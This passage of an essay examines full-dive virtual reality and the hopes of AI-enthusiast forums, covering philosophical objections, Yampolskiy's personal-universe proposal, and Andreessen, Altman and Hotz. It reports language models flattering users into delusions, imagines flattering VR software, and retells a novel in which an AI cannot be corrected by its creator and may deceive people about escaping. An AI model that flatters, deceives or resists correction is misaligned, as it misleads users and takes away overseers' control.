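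For FDVR the last two questions usually have reassuring answers. A user who remembers lying down and starting the program knows where they are, and they need not hold any false beliefs about the world outside. The question about the simulated world is harder, because a user can know that the sea is artificial and still be badly mistaken about what happens on it. Carlsmith imagines a physicist in a machine who devotes her life to studying the laws of her simulated universe, while the machine gives her data that are fake even by the simulation's own standards. She feels all the joy of discovery without discovering anything. The captain in the flattering voyage is similar. She believes she found the island by good navigation, but the software would have put an island wherever she went.

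Carlsmith claims that a person can reasonably want contact with reality for its own sake, and needn't give up that wish because a machine would feel better. He does not think everyone must care about such contact. Once the world's problems were solved, he would be glad for a friend who wanted to enter a machine to do so.

A user can be alone without being deceived, for example when playing chess against what they know is a program. Deception becomes a concern when an AI companion is so convincing that the user believes it loves them. If the companion is not conscious, that belief is false. If it is conscious, the user is not alone, but somebody has created a being to serve them, which raises a different objection.

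Yudkowsky sets aside conscious companions and argues against "catgirls", his term for romantic or sexual partners with no mind of their own, even for users who know what they have. He argues that romance is among the most complicated things people do, because it involves another brain and because sympathy ties each person's feelings to the other's. If people got that pleasure from partners designed to please them instead, he thinks one of the most complex parts of human life would become simpler. He imagines men and women retreating to their ideal artificial partners and having nothing more to do with each other. He would prefer small changes to people's behavior or desires that made real couples happier, but he admits he can't show that this preference should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

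One reader replied that Yudkowsky had pictured partners who were too easy. A chess computer has no mind either, but it plays to win, and the best player in the world might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. Likewise, a well-designed companion could be difficult, surprising and good for its owner. This answers the worry about simplicity well, but not the point about sympathy. A chess player doesn't need the opponent to enjoy the game, while a person in love usually wants the other person to be happy, and a companion without a mind can't be happy.

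Another reader asked whether an unconscious lover was worse than involuntary celibacy. The question matters because Yudkowsky mostly compares artificial partners with good human relationships, which some users don't have. His argument is more persuasive against companions that replace people a user already knows. Daily Philosophy's *Simulating Pleasure* offers such replacements with some irony, promising friends who always show up on time and a family that always appreciates you.

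### A defense of the shared world

Rodley's thesis defends fully immersive virtual societies whose citizens know they are in a simulation. Rodley points out that in Nozick's machine, experiences follow a script, the user doesn't know about the machine, everyone else is simulated, and nobody can leave early. Today's virtual reality normally has none of these features, and he sees no reason why a perfected version should have them. Even granting, for the sake of argument, that Chalmers is wrong and simulated things aren't fully real, he thinks virtual societies could offer genuine accomplishments, lasting places and a chance to make a difference. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) cites Second Life as an existing example of an online world where users find meaning and fulfillment.

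Rodley then answers a complaint he calls "too-goodism", the idea that a life with so much choice and so little risk would be bad for people. The objections are that nobody would have earned such a life, that it would become monotonous, that abundance would dull people's responses or leave them unable to choose, and that it would harm children's development. He argues that a virtual society could deal with these problems and might handle some of them better than ordinary life does.

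Rodley is more worried about who would hold power. A town that loses electricity still has streets where neighbors can talk, but a virtual town disappears for anyone who loses their connection, and for everyone if the servers and their backups fail. So whoever controls the servers controls something as basic as food and water. Rodley proposes five safeguards: reducing the rewards for seizing power, protections that nobody can alter, control divided among many stakeholders, emergency measures, and openness about how the society operates combined with privacy for its citizens.

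The defense works well for the voyage with a human crew but does little to justify a private paradise. Rodley's reasoning also suggests how a society might move from the first to the second. He expects users to want abundance and to leave worlds that don't offer it for worlds that do. The same competition for users could favor worlds that flatter them over worlds where they can fail.

### Where each objection applies

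The charge of wireheading applies to the last two settings of the voyage, though only partly to the fourth, where pleasure still comes through the senses. Carlsmith's worry about false discoveries also begins at the fourth setting. Yudkowsky's objection can begin at the second, if the user falls in love with one of the AI sailors. Nozick's concern about a man-made reality applies to every setting, but it is the easiest for a part-time user to live with, since they return to the rest of reality every evening.

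Whether FDVR is escapism depends on the duties a person leaves behind, not on the settings. The same difficult voyage could be a hobby for one person but neglect for another who has left a child in the next room. Thought experiments usually tell people to ignore such duties, and many can't. Some of Weijers's students refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others, and in a separate study one philosopher said they could not ignore "my husband and son". Automation could end the need to earn a living without ending these obligations, so people could still use even the most demanding and sociable version of FDVR to neglect those who depend on them.

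## What does the dream show about accelerationist hopes for AI?

FDVR threads on r/singularity don't represent accelerationist opinion as a whole. The subreddit includes people who want FDVR without wanting AI companies to hurry, as well as accelerationists who have no interest in virtual worlds. Some of the keenest accelerationists have also set up their own forums.

### The forums that want AI faster

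One of these is r/accelerate, which Latin Times (2025) describes as a pro-AI alternative to more sceptical forums such as r/singularity. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, a directory of Reddit communities, reproduces the self-descriptions of two such forums without their names. The larger has about 31,000 members, less than one percent of r/singularity's size. It excludes "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs" (decels are people who want AI development to slow down). The smaller has 125 members and also excludes neutrals.

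In 2025 r/accelerate's moderators announced that they had quietly banned more than 100 users. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, these users believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. One moderator blamed language models, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" (glazing is excessive flattery). Latin Times adds that OpenAI had recently admitted its GPT-4o model became "overly supportive but disingenuous" because the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

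The bans were unrelated to FDVR, but the moderators objected to the same fault that spoils the flattering voyage, where the crew admire the captain whatever the captain does. Although they ran a forum for AI enthusiasts, they thought a machine could please its user too much. The same moderator also wrote of "unstable and narcissistic personalities", an amateur diagnosis based only on posts.

Accelerationists outside r/singularity have had other concerns. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 essay about the online movement known as e/acc, doesn't mention virtual worlds. It describes the movement as a mixture of startup founders, far-right posters and venture capitalists, united mainly by rebellion, and declares it mostly dead, because believing in AI stopped being distinctive once everyone agreed that AI mattered. A commenter, who doesn't mention virtual worlds either, asks whether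 e/acc was ever more than a demand for an unregulated tech industry.

An older, philosophical accelerationism had even less in common with FDVR. Ecstatic Integration traces it to the Ccru, a group that wanted to free machines from people and asked why human desires should come first. Its members would have had little interest in a superintelligence used to fulfill human fantasies, such as smoking with hobbits.

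### How much r/singularity talks about FDVR

FDVR is a recurring topic on r/singularity, but probably not a leading one. The sceptic of January 2024 wrote that full dive comes up frequently in futurist communities, and the surviving threads run from 2022 to 2026. But the Lurk Report's review of one month in 2026 found that robots were the biggest subject, with 26 posts and more than 8,700 comments. The other subjects were AI-made films, the ownership of AI, arguments over evidence and trust in automated systems, and FDVR does not appear. One writer covering one month could easily miss a small, steady topic, but probably not a dominant one.

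An earlier study, *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023), gives a similar impression. It collected 33,912 Reddit comments about AI from the six months after ChatGPT's release. r/singularity supplied 6,797 of them, nearly three times as many as any other forum. GPT-3.5 labeled each comment positive, neutral or negative. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/singularity, while the reverse was true on r/technology and r/Futurology. The ten largest topics ranged from machine consciousness to job automation, and none was about living in virtual worlds.

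That study is now dated, since the forum had about 955,000 members at the time, roughly a quarter of its present size. Its search terms were names of AI products and phrases such as "artificial intelligence", so it could also have missed FDVR threads that used none of them. r/singularity may have become gloomier since then, as the Latin Times's description implies, but a passing remark in a news article is weak evidence of that.

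About a fifth of the answers in the December 2022 thread, which invited daydreams, mentioned virtual worlds. Most forum posts about FDVR are short and give few reasons, but several better-known writers have argued at length for something similar, so their assumptions are easier to examine.

### A universe for each person

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gives the most formal version in *Personal Universes* (2019). He starts from the problem of making a superintelligence act on human values, which he divides into three tasks: learning what each person values, combining those values into something everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that researchers will solve the first task, sets aside how to encode the values in a machine, and proposes a way to avoid the second task.

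Combining values is hard even in small groups. Suppose three people must decide what to do with a valley. Ana ranks the options forest, farms, town. Ben ranks them farms, town, forest, and Cleo ranks them town, forest, farms. Two of the three prefer forest to farms, two prefer farms to town, and two prefer town to forest. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. This is Condorcet's paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Yampolskiy cites work on both and concludes that merging everyone's moral preferences is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests.

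He would give Ana, Ben and Cleo a valley each. A superintelligence would run an "individual simulated universe" for every person and keep adjusting it to what that person would want on reflection. The universe need not be pleasant or fair. Its user could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could ask for challenges that get harder as their skill grows, as in a well-designed game. Users could be software copies of people, or living people who use FDVR to enter a perfect simulation while robots look after their bodies.

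The proposal is attractive because people wouldn't have to agree on how everyone should live, and users could undo actions they regret. Yampolskiy also argues that if the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside that universe, but this holds only if the failed AI can't reach the computers outside.

Yampolskiy claims that private universes are strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be served less well. That exception leaves out many people who wish others no harm. Ana may want a real forest with real owls to exist, whether or not she ever sees it. Ben may want the actual Ana to come to dinner. A simulation can give them the experience of an owl or a guest, but it can satisfy these wishes only by deceiving them. Yampolskiy allows people to visit each other's universes, or to share one if they agree on its values, with a "divorce" option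 if they fall out. But then they have to compromise again, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

It also returns outside the simulations. The computers need energy and materials, and some authority has to decide how much each person gets. Yampolskiy suggests that software copies of one person, taken at different ages, could each have their own universe. Someone with a thousand copies would use a thousand times the resources, so other people would reasonably want a say in how many copies a person can have.

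Yampolskiy himself lists several unsolved problems. People with extreme preferences might sabotage other universes or the physical world, and the superintelligence that allocates resources could also cause trouble. A measure of how well a universe serves its user would be hard to design and easy to abuse. He leaves the security of the whole system to future work. He expects the physical world to be easier to protect once most people have left it, but fewer people would then be there to notice if something went wrong.

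A tyrant's simulated universe is harmless only if its subjects can't suffer. Yampolskiy supposes that they would be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but experience nothing, so his plan needs a reliable way to make such beings and confirm that they feel nothing. He also thinks users should probably forget that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing around them is real. Most FDVR fans imagine knowing where they are, and forgetting would bring back the deception that makes Nozick's machine disturbing.

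Yampolskiy, who is worried about superintelligence, sees the private paradise as a way around human disagreement, so the idea isn't peculiar to accelerationists. An r/singularity user who asks for a game made just for them may only want a good game.

### Reality privilege

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen bases a different argument for virtual life on how most people live now. In a 2021 interview, quoted in Rough Type's *Meanings of the metaverse*, he said that a small share of people enjoy "Reality Privilege", meaning beautiful surroundings, plenty to do and fascinating people to work with and date. For everyone else, he argued, the online world is or will be far richer than the physical one. He told critics who call this dystopian and want to improve reality first that reality has had 5,000 years to get good and is still not good for most people, so he would rather build online worlds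 that make life wonderful for everyone.

Nicholas Carr, who writes the blog Rough Type, replies that this would do nothing about the material gap between rich and poor. He expects the gap to widen, because privileged people would build the virtual worlds, own them and profit from them. They would also have less crowded beaches and an excuse to stop feeling responsible for anyone else. He doubts that life inside would be equal either. Nike was filing trademark applications for digital sneakers while Mark Zuckerberg was presenting Facebook's plans for a virtual world. Andreessen was an early investor in Facebook and sat on its board, so he had a financial interest in the question.

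Carr is right about the surroundings, and full dive would make the problem worse. The user's body would still be in the damp apartment, but the user wouldn't notice the leak in the ceiling. Carr's reply is weaker when nobody can improve the surroundings. A dying patient who can't leave bed has no reason to wait for a better reality, and the later *Sword Art Online* stories give such patients a full-dive machine.

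The figure of 5,000 years is also misleading. Most of the progress in child survival and literacy came in the last 200 years, so the long failure before that is a poor guide to what people can now achieve. Advanced AI would weaken the argument further, because if it could run a convincing world for every person on Earth, it could presumably also fix the ceiling. After AGI, virtual compensation would matter mainly for things that can't be mass-produced, such as a particular beach or the love of a particular person, and FDVR could offer only substitutes for those.

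The threads don't show that FDVR fans are poor or lonely, as one might conclude from Andreessen's argument. The man who planned to fall in love with an AI woman may have been lonely, or curious, or partly joking. The original poster of the December 2022 thread looked forward to a wife and children as well as full dive. The sceptic of January 2024 thought the price of a home motion rig was "not unreasonable" for a serious hobbyist, which doesn't suggest poverty. To learn more, researchers would have to survey r/singularity members about their money, friendships and mood, and compare those who want FDVR with those who don't.

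### Servers, bodies and the way out

People usually describe their ideal full-dive world as they would experience it, leaving out the body on a bed connected to somebody's computers. The blogger vatsadev is unusual in considering who would own those computers. Vatsadev expects full dive to run on remote servers at first, so companies could sell it by subscription, as they do with most software. In vatsadev's bad scenario, one company "controls and overprices everything", and its customers want it to collapse so that they can be free, but also need it to keep the servers running.

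An ordinary subscriber can leave a service that doubles its price, but someone whose friends, house and ten years of work exist only on one company's servers would probably pay. Members of r/singularity understand the danger of concentrated ownership. In the thread on basic income that The Lurk Report describes, a commenter argued that "UBI would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and called for broader, collective ownership. If people spent most of a basic income on full-dive subscriptions, much of the money would go back to those owners.

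The user's body also needs care. Yampolskiy, in a parenthesis, gives this job to robots. Somebody would still have to pay for the robots and decide when to interrupt the user. If a scan found a tumor, for example, the user might have to wake up and choose a treatment.

Leaving full-dive VR would take more than the working log-out button that the trapped players in *Sword Art Online* needed. Long-term users would also need muscles strong enough to carry them, and a home and an income to come back to. They would have to know that there was an outside world, which Yampolskiy's forgetful users would not. A timer could wake users once a year so they could decide whether to continue, but only if someone outside guaranteed that no one could switch it off.

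Yampolskiy quotes an attempt to word such a guarantee by the now-defunct Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to write wishes so precisely that a powerful system could not misinterpret them. Its wish for immortality is one long sentence that specifies how fast wounds should heal and how many days of illness a year are acceptable. It also lets the wisher die at any time by saying "I wish to be dead" five times without interruption. Yampolskiy calls even this wording far from foolproof.

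He also quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who imagines a "Singleton", a single supreme power, ruling the physical world and protecting the computers while everyone enjoys complete freedom in their own virtual world. People would control everything except the power that could switch them off. Dividing that power among many people would reduce the danger, but they would then have to agree on how to use it, which private universes were supposed to make unnecessary.

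### Altman, Hotz and Prime Intellect

Prominent technologists disagree about how attractive such a future would be. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, speculated that true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces might arrive by 2035, and wrote that "at least some people will probably decide to 'plug in'". He doesn't explain what they would plug into. He may have meant a simulated world or, since he describes a gradual "merge" a few lines later, a direct link between the brain and AI.

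Altman was also describing a minority. In the same sentence he predicts that many people will live much as they do now, and earlier in the post he expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. His example of badly aligned AI bears more directly on FDVR. He criticizes social media feeds for exploiting people's short-term preferences at the expense of what they want in the long run, and the software behind the flattering voyage would use storms to do the same. He proposes solving alignment and then spreading superintelligence widely so that no person, company or country has too much of it, a rule that would have to restrain the company he runs.

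The programmer George Hotz is horrified by the idea of an AI-made paradise. Writing as geohot (2026) in *My Empire of Dirt* on 17 November, he predicted that trying to dominate the world with self-improving AI would lead to a third world war. Some people, he wrote, fantasize that "the Correlation Effect" and "a magical Change" will end the violence. He was 99% sure that this wouldn't happen, but found the prospect "so much more horrifying than war".

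Both phrases refer to *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel that Roger Williams wrote in 1994 and published online in 2002. A technologist named Lawrence builds a supercomputer, Prime Intellect, which must obey Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law forbids it to let a human come to harm through inaction. Prime Intellect discovers the Correlation Effect, a quirk of quantum physics that lets it alter matter directly and so prevent almost any harm. In an event called the Change, it makes everyone immortal and rebuilds the universe as a far more compact store of information, keeping only what matters to people. Afterward, people can have nearly anything they ask for except a permanent death.

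About six hundred years later Caroline, whom Prime Intellect rescued from her deathbed, is bored and angry. For sport she dies in elaborate and painful ways, under contracts that forbid Prime Intellect to save her until the instant of death, when it restores her. After learning that Prime Intellect has destroyed distant alien life as a possible threat to humans, she seeks out Lawrence and finds that he can't control his machine. Together they force it to undo the Change. They wake up young and naked on an empty Earth, raise children and eventually die.

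The novel removes some of the usual worries about FDVR. There are no subscriptions, no greedy owner and no neglected bodies, and Prime Intellect is trying to help. The remaining worry is that nobody can correct the system. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams says Lawrence's real failure was building an AI that prevents him from fixing what is wrong.

Williams also argues that power doesn't make people happy, because they enjoy accomplishing things. He had known card counters so skilled that blackjack bored them, even when they played for huge sums. Yampolskiy would answer that a private universe can be as difficult as its user likes. Caroline's contracts already give her real pain and a convincing death, but she loses nothing by dying. A world might do better if its users could lose something they cared about, such as the months of progress at stake in the hardest voyage.

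A novel can't establish how real people would feel after six hundred years of granted wishes, and Hotz gives no argument for preferring a war to finding out. He does support some forms of AI. In July 2026, in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he called for AI that runs on its owner's hardware and never refuses a request, and wrote, "If you can't kick it, it's not aligned with you." Such AI would protect a full-dive user from whoever owned the servers, but only once the software could run at home. Obedience alone isn't enough, since Prime Intellect obeys nearly everyone. It fails Hotz's other condition, that the owner can physically reach the machine, because Lawrence and Caroline can't.

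In the same post, Hotz dismisses the Correlation Effect as impossible. Williams acknowledges in *Technical Background* that he needed it for the plot and assumed that the universe is a big computer to make it work. He is less hostile to the singularity than his novel might suggest. He thinks people need such machines because technology has already outgrown what human values can sanely handle, and he suggests that immortals might stay happy by periodically forgetting part of their lives.

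He also offers another reading of the ending, in which Lawrence and Caroline might wake up in an unwritten next chapter, still inside Prime Intellect's world. The empty Earth, the children and the hard years of farming would then have been a simulation, which the machine gave them because it had worked out that they needed to believe they had escaped.
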